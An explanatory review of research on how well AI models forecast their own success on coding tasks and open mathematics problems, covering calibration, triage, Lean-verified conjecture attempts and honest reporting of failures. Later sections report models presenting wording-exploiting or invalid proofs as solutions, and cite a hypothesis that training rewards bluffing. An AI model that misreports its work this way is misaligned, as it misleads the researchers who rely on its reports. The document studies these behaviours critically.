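Barkan and colleagues tested whether experience corrects these forecasts by offering models coding contracts that earned $1 for a success and lost $1 for a failure. Each model worked through 512 sequences of nine contracts, on which a perfect forecaster would have averaged 50 cents per contract. They also told each model in its instructions that an earlier failure on a contract it had accepted was a sign of overconfidence.

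Each model could complete only half of the tasks, yet every model's average forecast was still above 50% at the ninth contract. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 nevertheless increased their profits considerably, mainly by accepting fewer contracts, since their AUROCs rose only slightly. The AUROCs of several smaller models fell. More capable models generally did better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

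A small fall in stated confidence could have such a large effect because many forecasts lay not far above the level at which the models accepted a contract, so lowering them a little turned many acceptances into refusals. Barkan and colleagues grouped the contracts by how much money the model had made so far and looked for a threshold of stated confidence that separated accepted contracts from declined ones. Such a threshold predicted nearly all the decisions. The pattern of thresholds also showed that every model was risk-averse, meaning that it required better than even odds to risk a dollar to win a dollar.

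The choice of tasks should have made it easier for models to predict their own success. To give every model an even chance, the experimenters used 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. (They adjusted the set for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later.) A model could have told many of these apart by their general difficulty, without knowing its own abilities. Borderline tasks, which some models solve and others don't, would have required more self-knowledge.

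### Confidence during the work

Barkan and colleagues expected an agent to judge its chances of success better once it had read the code and tried a fix or two. They gave ten model configurations, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked for a new estimate of those chances after every tool call.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' AUROC first rose and then fell below its starting value. The models quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, which improved the ranking, but their confidence on the other tasks slowly caught up. Most of the OpenAI models improved their ranking as they worked, but GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort did not. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and some did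 worse.

Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence moved in the opposite direction. They asked for estimates after 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps.

| Model | Mean estimate (25%, 50%, 75%) | AUROC (25%, 50%, 75%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Claude Opus 4.5 lost confidence on 97% of the tasks and ended up underconfident, estimating a 17% chance of success when it succeeded 27% of the time. Confidence fell by similar amounts on successes and failures, so the drop was not a useful warning of failure. The only statistically significant difference was that Claude's estimates fell more on attempts that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). A rule that stopped the agent when its confidence dropped would have ended many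 attempts that went on to succeed.

It is unclear why confidence rose in one experiment and fell in the other, because the experiments differed in several ways. Barkan and colleagues questioned the model that was doing the work, in the same conversation. Kaddour and colleagues had a second agent review the record of the work, and the agent's prompt mentioned signs of confusion as something to consider. The models and the difficulty of the tasks also differed. In both experiments, average confidence could change a lot without the model getting better at telling success from failure.

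In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether an agent can judge if it should continue. They recorded complete runs, then showed the same model each run up to a given turn and asked it either to estimate the remaining cost or to say that it could no longer finish within the budget. In runs that failed, after 60% of the budget had been used, the models still judged more than 70% of the time that they could succeed.

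The score for detecting failure combines the share of warnings that were right with the share of hopeless positions that drew a warning. On SWE-bench tasks, it was 52% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 49% for Claude Opus 4.7, 33% for Qwen3 235B, 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 21% for GPT-5.2 Instant. On questions that required several searches, every model except Qwen3 scored below 6%. The warnings were still useful despite their errors, because stopping a run when the model declared it impossible saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

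### Does it help to ask for bugs?

In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary reviewer estimated whether an agent's finished patch was correct. The bug-finding reviewer was told to look for edge cases, failures and gaps before giving its estimate.

One task was to make a missing identifier appear in search results from Open Library, an online book catalogue. The patch added the identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer had thought the patch looked right and given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer had given it 25%, after noticing that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the results.

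The reviewer found a real fault in this case, but the average improvement in calibration doesn't show that it usually found one. Most patches failed, so a prompt that lowered every estimate of success would also have improved calibration. To separate fault-finding from general pessimism, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for good patches and for bad ones.

| Model | Fall on patches that passed | Fall on patches that failed |
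|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates almost equally for correct and incorrect patches, so the bug hunt gave the user no new information about which patches to trust. Rescaling the ordinary estimates improves calibration more. Platt scaling does this by fitting an S-shaped curve to attempts with known outcomes, then using the curve to convert stated probabilities into more realistic ones. It reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug-finding prompt only reduced it to 0.30. The curve can lower the estimates by as much as the outcomes require, whereas the prompt left them 26 points too high on average. But rescaling doesn't change how the patches are ranked, so the new estimates are no more useful for choosing between them.

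For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further on the bad patches than on the successful ones, and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude. We would expect this if the models were finding real faults. But neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude), and there were only 22 successful patches for Gemini and 27 for Claude.

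The distinction matters more for open problems. Platt scaling needs known outcomes from similar tasks, and a mathematician with a new conjecture has few of these. She can always ask the model to find errors in a proof, but if the request only lowers the model's confidence in general, its estimate will fall as readily for a correct proof as for a wrong one. The bug-finding review cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23, which is cheap if it finds real faults even occasionally.

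A second opinion from another company's model may help less than expected. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, and 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right. A preference for their own work does not explain the models' overconfidence. In a small test of 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, and both were overconfident about every set of patches.

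The record of an agent's work sometimes predicts failure better than the agent's own stated confidence. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026), the stated confidence of a large Qwen coding agent had an AUROC of 0.57. A much smaller model, trained to imitate the agent, reached 0.77 using only the agent's output. Better prediction does not necessarily lead to better decisions, however. Using the smaller model's score to veto the agent's work lowered task success from 49% to 44% in one test and from 64% to 63% in another.

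### Choosing which problems to attempt

A mathematician with thirty conjectures and a fixed computing budget needs more than one forecast to decide which problems a model should attempt, in what order, and how much computation to use on each. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested these decisions in 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning. The problems were single questions rather than long tasks, drawn from competition mathematics, graduate-level science, coding and Humanity's Last Exam.

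They first recorded which problems each model solved and how many tokens it used. They then gave the model a pool of about 30 problems and half the tokens it had needed for all of them. Without trying any of the problems, it had to write an ordered plan with a token allowance for each one it chose. If V is the number of problems that the plan solves, its efficiency is

η = (V − V_random) / (V_best − V_random)

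where V_random is the average result of taking the problems in random order, and V_best is the best possible result for someone who knows in advance what the model can solve and at what cost. Suppose a random order solves 8 problems and the best plan solves 14. A plan that solves 9 then has an efficiency of 1/6, or about 0.17.

When the token allowances were advisory, each problem used as many tokens as it had needed before. Average efficiency was then 0.10, meaning the plans gained only a tenth of what perfect knowledge would have gained over a random order. When the allowances were binding, a problem that received too few tokens earned nothing but still used up its share, and average efficiency fell to −0.60.

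The models' poor estimates of how much budget each problem would need explain much of this fall. Splitting the budget equally among the same problems, in the same order, instead of using the models' own allocations would have recovered 57% of the difference. Efficiency was still negative in 66 of the 71 pools that contained only problems the model had already solved.

The figure of −0.60 may make the models look worse than they are, because the random order used for comparison was not constrained by token allowances. The scoring also assumed that a model would use as many tokens as before, although one that knew its allowance might have written a shorter solution. The models were mostly small or mid-sized, such as GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the result does not cover the strongest models of 2026.

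Extended reasoning generally improved accuracy but did not consistently improve the plans. It did help models leave out unanswerable questions. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta mixed such questions into the science pools, the ten models left out an average of 26% of them without extended reasoning and 47% with it. In the AbstentionBench comparisons, by contrast, reasoning models abstained less. But those comparisons were between models with different training, while Al Nazi and Roy Dipta changed the reasoning setting, in most cases on the same model. Leaving a question out of a plan may also be easier than declining to answer it when asked directly.

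### Models from the second half of 2026

These experiments used models from the spring of 2026 or earlier. Tests of newer models address parts of the question, but they measure progress reports, running time and success rates rather than forecasts of success.

In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), Wang, Wang and Wu had agents end each message to a simulated customer with a label for the current stage of the task, then checked the label against the actual state of the system. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at fewer than 12% of mid-task checkpoints, mostly because they named a stage they had already passed. GPT-6 Astra was right at all of these checkpoints once the researchers removed formatting that their program could not read. But after the task was complete, it was right only 48% of the time and otherwise reported an earlier stage. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a similar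 pattern.

Calling a finished task unfinished is the opposite of the overconfidence in the earlier experiments, but it may not always be a failure of self-assessment. Some tasks ended with the customer being passed to a human, and a model could reasonably think the customer's problem was still unsolved.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three agents how long they would take on 222 tasks and then timed them.

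| Model | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 2.6 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3.8 times |

These agents overestimated how long they would take, whereas the models in *BAGEN* more often underestimated how many more tokens they would need. An agent that overestimates its running time may still be too confident that its result will be correct, so forecasts of time or token use cannot replace forecasts of success.

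Overconfidence may also shrink because models succeed more often. GPT-6 Astra completed 48% of the 77 tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of long command-line jobs. If a model with that success rate still estimated its chance of success at 73%, as GPT-5.2-Codex did after its work, its overconfidence would be 25 points instead of 38, without any improvement in self-knowledge. Any comparison between model generations therefore needs AUROC as well.

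Models also can't fully predict whether they will complete a task, because the same agent may solve it once and fail it the next time. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) had nine models attempt each task four times, building on their own earlier code. The last column below, calculated from the published success rates, gives the share of tasks that a model would have solved at least once if every task had been equally hard for it and only luck had varied.

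| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks solved at least once | If only luck varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 54% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 35% |

Fable 5.1's successes were concentrated in relatively few tasks, so a good forecast could have identified many of them beforehand. The spread of Gemini 4 Argon's successes was much closer to what chance would produce, so a forecast could have identified fewer of them. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) reports the same difficulty in training a small agent, which learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. When luck matters this much, making several attempts may help more than improving the forecast, if a test can identify the one that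 worked.

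## Can a model predict which open problems it will solve?

On coding tasks, models overestimated their chances of success and predicted which tasks they would solve only slightly better than chance. The experimenters could score each of those forecasts with a hidden test suite. In August 2026, Khaitan and colleagues at Princeton and Rutgers tried the same exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on unsolved problems in mathematics. They chose geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes, because some of the team specialize in it and could judge the results.

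The team asked the model for open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions. Half were to be little known, and half familiar to specialists but not famous. The model listed 100 on August 12, 2026, and estimated its chance of solving each at between 0.50 and 0.99. It then worked on all 100 until September 1, with access to the web, research papers and mathematical software. Several copies of the model served as researchers and reviewers, and a solution counted only after a separate copy had checked it.

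### How 100 conjectures became 87

Eight of the conjectures were no longer open when the model gave its forecasts. It had solved two itself while compiling the list, and mathematicians had already published solutions to the remaining six. The model recognised that one of those six was solved but listed the other five as open, with forecasts between 0.50 and 0.65. Those five forecasts were wrong regardless of the model's ability. In AbstentionBench, models were good at recognising questions that nobody can answer, but here the model mistook solved questions for open ones.

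Two more conjectures, L2 and L30, were excluded because the model answered a flawed version of the problem. L2 concerns a differential equation with an adjustable exponent *a*. As listed, the conjecture is that for every *a* outside a certain interval, the only solutions of a certain kind are quadratic functions. The statement did not exclude *a* = 0, where the equation becomes 0 = 0 and every function satisfies it. The model gave the non-quadratic function ½(x² + y²) + x⁴ as a counterexample, which refuted the statement as written but did not address the intended conjecture.

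L30 is about generalised surfaces made of weighted sheets. According to the conjecture, if such a surface is in equilibrium and is close enough to a smooth surface at a point, it must lie inside the smooth surface near that point. The model took a flat plane and added infinitely many parallel planes at heights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with weights that shrink so fast that the extra planes have almost no effect near the point of contact. The original conjecture allows only whole-number weights, which rules out this construction, but the version on the list omitted that condition.

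Khaitan and colleagues blame their own wording and exclude both problems from the main analysis. That seems fair for a test of forecasting but a little generous to the model, because it was supposed to begin each attempt by reconstructing the exact statement in the source.

Three other entries turned out to contain no claim definite enough to be true or false. That leaves 87 problems, of which the model solved nine. Other people settled three more after the forecasts were made, and 75 stayed open. All 78 of these count as failures for the model.

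### What the Lean certificates establish

Every claimed solution has a certificate, a file that states the theorem and its proof in the formal language of Lean, a proof assistant. A small program called the kernel checks each step. The 13 certificates total about 13,000 lines and cover the nine solutions, L2, L30, and two problems solved before the forecasts. None contains the placeholder that lets an author skip a step. Errors of reasoning in the formal proofs are therefore very unlikely.

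The remaining doubts concern the theorems themselves. Lean's mathematical library lacks large parts of geometric analysis. When a proof needed a missing result, the team added it as a hypothesis, so Lean verified only that the conclusion follows if the hypothesis holds. The paper's abstract mentions such assumptions for "a couple of questions", but its appendix describes them for eight of the nine solutions. The ninth builds standard formulas into its definitions. Much of what the team assumed is established theory, so this is no great reason to doubt the solutions, but the verification is weaker than it might seem.

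By contrast, four certificates need essentially no assumptions, and all four belong to problems outside the nine. One is L5, which the model solved while compiling the list. Three mathematicians had conjectured that a certain weighted surface area of a convex body stays below 2 in every dimension. For a nine-dimensional cube with sides of length 4.8, it is

18 · e^(−1.44) · erf(1.2)⁸ ≈ 2.01

where erf is the error function from statistics. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that the conjecture is false.

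The kernel also does not check whether a formal theorem matches the conjecture in the source paper. To check this, the team had one model translate each Lean statement back into English and another compare the translation with the original. This caught two discrepancies in an earlier draft, and all 13 files now pass. L2 and L30 pass too, because their certificates faithfully render the flawed wording. A certificate also does not show that a result is new. Khaitan and colleagues acknowledge that they would need systematic literature searches to rule out rediscovery. If some of the nine had already been published, the success rate would be even lower.

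### Nine solved, 54 expected

The model's mean forecast on the 87 problems was 0.617, which corresponds to about 54 solutions. It found nine, a success rate of 0.103 (95% interval 0.055 to 0.185). The forecasts were higher than the actual success rate in every forecast band.

| Forecast | Problems | Mean forecast | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 |
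| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 |

The expected calibration error was 0.513, the same as the overconfidence, because all the gaps point in the same direction. The Brier score was 0.351, well above the 0.25 for saying 0.5 every time. How good could a forecaster with no insight into individual problems have been? Someone who knew only the base rate and gave every problem 0.103 would have scored

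0.103 × 0.897 ≈ 0.093

Nobody knew the base rate in August, but a precise estimate was hardly necessary, since a constant forecast of 0.3 would still have scored 0.13.

The model gained little by giving different problems different forecasts. If it had forecast its average, 0.617, for every problem, its Brier score would have been 0.356. Its actual forecasts improved on that by only 0.005. Most of the Brier score comes from the average forecast being too high.

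The model looks better on AUROC, which is not affected by that excess. It scored 0.714, so it ranked a success above a failure about 71% of the time. That is higher than any AUROC that Kaddour and colleagues measured for forecasts on long coding tasks, although the two sets of problems are too different to compare the scores directly.

What would the mathematician have gained from this ranking? If she had tried only the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 0.75, she would have got four solutions (24%). The other 70 problems yielded five (7%). But suppose she had taken the probabilities literally, and that each attempt used up a week that was otherwise worth 0.35 of a proof. Every forecast exceeds 0.35, so she would have started all 87, given up other work worth about 30 proofs and received nine. The ranking tells her where to begin, but not whether to begin at all. (Rescaling the forecasts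 might help with that, if the correction carries over to new problems.)

### Reductions mistaken for proofs

Khaitan and colleagues report that high forecasts often pointed to structure in a problem that the model could exploit. One compactness argument settled two linked problems that had forecasts of 0.70 and 0.80, and one method of simplifying equations settled three that had forecasts from 0.60 to 0.85.

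The failures among the high forecasts share a pattern, and L32 is the clearest case. A catenoid is the surface that a soap film forms between two rings, and its index counts the independent ways of deforming it that reduce its area. The conjecture says that a particular catenoid in hyperbolic space has index four. The model gave itself an 85% chance of solving it. It showed that the conjecture is equivalent to two explicit quantities having the right signs, and Lean confirms this equivalence, but the model could not prove that the quantities have those signs.

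The model gave its most confident forecast, 0.90, for a problem about the index of another minimal surface, but it again could not prove a set of inequalities. In other problems, the signs looked right in numerical tests, but the margin shrank to zero as a parameter approached an extreme value.

A reduction replaces one open problem with another, so the chance of a full proof is the chance that the reduction works times the chance of solving the new problem. If a model is 95% sure of the reduction but has only a 10% chance of proving the inequalities, its forecast should be below 10%. A forecast of 85% makes sense only if the last step is nearly routine, but in research the last step often contains most of the difficulty. On L32 the model recognised afterwards that it had no proof, though that is a separate skill from predicting whether it would find one.

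A second study suggests that partial progress is generally a poor guide to success. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, sampled 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics preprints and gave them to three OpenAI models in turn (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and GPT-6 Astra Pro). Each later model received only the problems still unresolved, along with the earlier attempts. The unresolved attempts contained a median of five to eight statements with proofs and read as though a solution was close. But neither the length of an attempt nor the number of statements it proved predicted whether the next model would succeed. According to one attempt by GPT-6 Astra Pro, a key inequality in the previous model's work was false.

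### How much of the ranking is self-knowledge?

The model was clearly overconfident in its 87 forecasts. Every forecast was at least 0.50, so a calibrated model would have solved about 43 or more of the problems, but this one solved nine. The ranking depends on only those nine successes, and there are several reasons to trust it less than the finding of overconfidence.

Five of the nine successes came from two arguments, so there were six separate achievements. Khaitan and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole groups of related problems instead of single ones, which gave a 95% interval for AUROC of 0.407 to 0.906. The true value could therefore be excellent or no better than chance. The comparison between 4 of 17 and 5 of 70 is similarly uncertain. Even if all the problems were independent, a random ranking would put four or more of the nine successes in the top 17 about 7% of the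 time.

The AUROC also depends on judgement calls about which problems count as solved. Counting L2 and L30 as solved lowers it from 0.718 to 0.660 on the 92 problems that were open at the time of the forecasts.

The results also differed between the two halves of the list. The model solved 8 of the 46 lesser-known problems, with an AUROC of 0.730, and 1 of the 46 better-known ones, with an AUROC of 0.167. The second AUROC is well below chance, but it depends on a single success. That problem had a forecast of 0.50, the minimum, so it tied with 15 failures and ranked below the other 30. Had the model solved a different problem instead, the AUROC could have been close to 1.

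The average forecasts in the two halves are more informative. Calculated from the published list, they were 0.65 for the lesser-known problems and 0.58 for the better-known ones. The model's forecasts were therefore only 7 percentage points lower for the better-known problems, while its success rate fell from 17% to 2%. It failed to solve two problems that received some of its highest forecasts in the better-known half, 0.85 and 0.80. These were the pentagon and hexagon cases of a classical question about drums: whether the regular shape gives the lowest note among drums with the same number of sides and the same area.

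A mathematician could have used obscurity as a guide instead of the model's forecasts. Seventeen problems drawn at random from all 87 would include 1.8 of the solved ones on average, and seventeen drawn from the lesser-known half would include about three. The seventeen problems to which the model gave the highest chances of success included four. The forecasts may still have added something, since their AUROC within the lesser-known half was no lower than overall, but an advantage of about one problem is weak evidence.

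The paper also does not report how many attempts, agents or tokens each problem received. If the campaign put more work into problems that looked promising, the forecasts would have been partly self-fulfilling. Khaitan and colleagues concede that unequal effort could contribute to the ranking, so their results do not establish a saving in computation. It is also unclear whether the attempts matched the "one or two focused sessions" in the forecast question, since the original catalogue of problems assumed several weeks of work.

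The request may have inflated the forecasts. The model had to find 100 problems that it gave at least a 50% chance of solving, and 21 of the 92 forecasts for open problems were exactly 0.50, so it may have rounded doubtful cases up to fill the quota. Selection can also inflate forecasts. If a model's estimates are noisy but correct on average across a field's conjectures, the ones it rates highest will mostly be ones it has overestimated. The gap of 51 points is therefore probably larger than it would be for conjectures chosen by somebody else, but it is the relevant gap when a model is asked to choose its own problems.

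Nothing is known about forecasts below 50%, which matter most for deciding when to decline a problem. Forecasts of 5% may be far more reliable than forecasts of 85%.

### Other forecasts and base rates

Jenne and colleagues provide the closest thing to a second test. Before any attempt, an older GPT model scored the conjectures for "viability", meaning how likely a solution was in the near term. The mean score was 0.34 for conjectures that newer models later proved and 0.26 for those they left unresolved. The difference is statistically significant, but the two groups' scores overlap a great deal.

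Unlike the geometric analysis forecasts, these scores came from a model that did not do the work itself, so they estimate how hard a problem is rather than what the forecaster can do. If they predict success about as well as a model's forecasts about itself, the self-forecasts may not involve much self-knowledge. The two studies are too different to settle this.

The scores may also have been too low. The three models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples for the 200 conjectures, and 84% of these passed a review. But the reviewer was a fresh copy of the model that had produced the answer, and many of the counterexamples exploit the wording, as L2 and L30 do. One model offered the trivial group, which has a single element, as a counterexample to a conjecture in number theory. Another model used a graph with one vertex and called this a "literal counterexample". Jenne and colleagues warn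 against reading their figures as rates of newly solved problems.

A forecaster can also start from how often models solve problems of the same kind, but those rates vary enormously.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these questions, picked the ones he considered hardest and most interesting. The models had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. A model may find a correct argument but fail to formalise it, so these results may understate mathematical ability.

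*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) takes 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers from an earlier Google DeepMind project. In that project, Gemini selected 500 conjectures from a pool of 2,649, partly for being good candidates for automated proof, so the selection was, in a loose sense, a forecast of which ones could be solved. Google DeepMind's system resolved 9% of the 492. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% with much simpler tools and at similar cost. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a random subset of 100, with the budget raised from $50 to $200 per conjecture.

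We can't tell from the success rates whether Gemini selected conjectures well, because nobody ran the same systems on the ones it passed over. The rates do show that a forecast about a conjecture goes out of date quickly. A system can have a reasonable chance of solving a problem that its predecessor was unlikely to solve, and success rates rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending.

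A problem's reputation is a limited guide to choosing a base rate. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts averaged 0.58 on better-known problems, and it solved one of them. But it also proved the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, a question about networks that had been open for about 50 years. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that this took just under an hour with 64 copies working in parallel. Scientific American described the proof as needing few new ideas and mostly pushing known methods a bit further. Some famous problems are evidently easier than they look, and it may be impossible to know which ones before somebody tries.

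### Are mathematicians any better?

Khaitan and colleagues remark that human mathematicians are also fairly miscalibrated and often spend years on problems with no sign of a solution. They cite no evidence. The claim may well be true, but nobody seems to have scored mathematicians' forecasts about their own open problems against the outcomes, so any comparison with models has to rely on related cases.

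Mathematicians and computer scientists have made public predictions about their field. *The P=?NP Poll* (Gasarch, 2002) asked theorists when someone would settle whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly. Of the 79 who answered, 17 expected a resolution by 2019. The problem was still open that year, when the blog post *Third Poll on P vs NP and related Questions is out now* (2019) announced a new round of the survey. A group that gives an event about a one in five chance should not be surprised when it doesn't happen, so this isn't evidence of overconfidence.

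The poll's comments give more information about individuals. Ron Fagin of IBM wrote that he had proved a closely related statement at least twice and its opposite at least twice. His longest-lasting proof held up for about three days. Béla Bollobás and a colleague celebrated their proof with a dinner before they found the fatal mistake in it.

The best data on researchers' forecasts of their own projects' success come from medicine. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked the leaders of newly registered trials for three probabilities and waited for the results.

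| Forecast | Mean forecast | Actual rate | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant result on the main outcome (104 trials) | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment (281 trials) | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Completion on time (536 trials) | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.55 |

On the scientific question, the trial leaders were overconfident by 16 points, against 51 for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and they ranked their trials about as well as the model ranked its conjectures. On timing they were overconfident by 59 points and scarcely better than chance at ranking. Which row is the right comparison? A trial leader who predicts a significant result is predicting how nature will turn out. One who predicts completion on time is predicting whether the team will finish a hard job within a limit, which seems closer to solving a conjecture in one or two sessions. (Only 17% of the leaders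 replied, and each gave a forecast for a single trial, so the figures describe the group and not any one person.)

Psychologists have tested how people forecast whether they will solve a problem, though on much smaller problems. In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) gave students five algebra exercises and five puzzles that require a sudden insight, such as how to plant four trees so that each is equally far from all the others (the solution is to plant one on a hill). Before starting, the students ranked the problems by how likely they were to solve them in four minutes and estimated the probability for each.

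Participants expected to solve 73% of the algebra exercises and solved 55%. They expected to solve 59% of the puzzles and solved 34%. Algebra and the puzzles differed more in how well participants' predictions ranked the problems they solved above those they didn't. Converted from the correlation the paper reports, the AUROC was 0.70 for algebra and 0.54 for the puzzles, and the puzzle result was not distinguishable from chance. Palmer (2002) repeated the comparison with 32 adults and again found more overestimation on insight problems.

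The students could presumably see the method for an algebra problem in advance and judge whether they could carry it out, but they could see no method for the puzzles until they had the answer. If open conjectures also come in both kinds, a model might forecast well on those that can be solved by a long calculation using known methods and badly on those that need a new idea. That would fit GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's record, in which high forecasts succeeded where known techniques applied. This is a guess, because nobody has sorted the 87 conjectures this way.

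Metcalfe and Wiebe also describe an earlier experiment in which people rated every ten seconds how close they felt to a solution. Those who solved an insight problem mostly felt no closer until just before they found the answer, while those who got it wrong tended to feel steadily closer. L32 looks a little like the latter, with real and visible progress towards a proof that was never found.

Metcalfe and Wiebe ranked the problems by how many of the students had solved them, and this ranking predicted each student's results much better than the student's own forecasts did. Its AUROC works out to 0.80 for algebra and about 0.89 for the puzzles. A mathematician choosing among conjectures might likewise learn more from how other models have done on similar problems than from a model's estimate of its own chances. But a conjecture that nobody has tried has no such record, and if several models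 have tried one and failed, she may never hear about it.

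## Do models say so when they have not found a proof?

A model that forecasts badly may still report its results honestly. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra did so on the catenoid conjecture L32. Its forecast was far too high, but it recognised afterwards that it had no proof. Honest reporting may matter more to the mathematician than accurate forecasting, because a false proof wastes her time, whereas a bad forecast wastes computing time.

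Measuring this requires problems that are new to the model but that somebody can grade. In *First Proof* (February 2026), eleven mathematicians posed ten questions from their own research, most of them lemmas from larger works, and posted the answers in encrypted form. The mathematicians already had proofs of at most five pages, so these were not quite open research problems. But no model could look up the proofs, because they were unpublished.

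### How Aletheia decides whether to answer

One of the systems that tried them was Aletheia, a mathematics agent that Google DeepMind built on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons at length. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts, which all call the same underlying model. A generator writes a proof, a verifier looks for errors in it, and a reviser rewrites faulty drafts. Aletheia returns a draft if the verifier approves it, and returns no solution if it reaches a preset limit on attempts first. An abstention therefore shows only that the verifier approved no draft within the limit, not that Aletheia judged the problem to be beyond its ability.

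Feng and colleagues observed that a model catches its own errors more often when it reads the finished draft without the thinking that led to it. They suggest two explanations. Training may reward models for bluffing, much as Kalai and colleagues argue for factual questions, in which case the model could have admitted the gap. Or a long chain of thought may act as misleading evidence for its own conclusion, in which case the model is really persuaded. A separate reading should help either way, so we cannot tell from Aletheia's success which explanation is right.

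The design makes Aletheia answer less often on harder problems. On 30 International Mathematical Olympiad-style problems, it returned 29 solutions, with 98.3% accuracy. On PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. Feng and colleagues add that their work with mathematicians was more efficient because Aletheia reported when it had failed.

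### Six answers and four blanks

Google DeepMind reported that Aletheia answered six of the ten First Proof questions and gave no answer to the other four. For each of the six, most of the experts the company consulted judged the answer correct, though the vote on Problem 8 was five to two. A mathematician would want a model to give either a correct proof or none, and this result is close to that.

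The result is a "best of 2", however. Aletheia produced two sets of answers, A and B, and a problem counts as solved if either answer is right. According to *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), answer B to Problem 7 is valid, but answer A contains a well-hidden fatal error about multiplicity. Answer A also gives a second proof, but it relies on the first. Someone who received only answer A would have had an invalid proof that Aletheia's verifier had approved. The accuracy of the individual answers was therefore lower than the perfect score on the six problems.

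OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents attempts at all ten problems by an unreleased model that was still in training. The company first thought six were probably correct, but withdrew that judgement on Problem 2 after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. That left five attempts with a high chance of being correct and several under review.

The entries are too different to show that Aletheia knew its limits and OpenAI's model did not. OpenAI's staff picked the best of a few attempts on some problems, suggested strategies to retry, and asked for clearer versions of some proofs after hearing from experts. siliconreckoner, in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, objects that the project's rules forbade such help, though the organisers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules in that round. OpenAI also presented its submissions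 as attempts, so a weak one is not necessarily a false claim by the model. The change of mind about Problem 2 shows that people with a strong interest in the answer could read a wrong proof and believe it. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that the organisers found some of the submitted solutions nearly impossible to vet.

### The same agent on 700 Erdős problems

Google DeepMind had already tried Aletheia on a harder set, the 700 conjectures then listed as open in Bloom's database of Erdős problems. Aletheia returned proposed solutions to 212 of them. Human experts could grade 200 of these, with the following results.

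| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Right, but not for the problem as intended | 50 | 25% |
| Right as intended | 13 | 6.5% |

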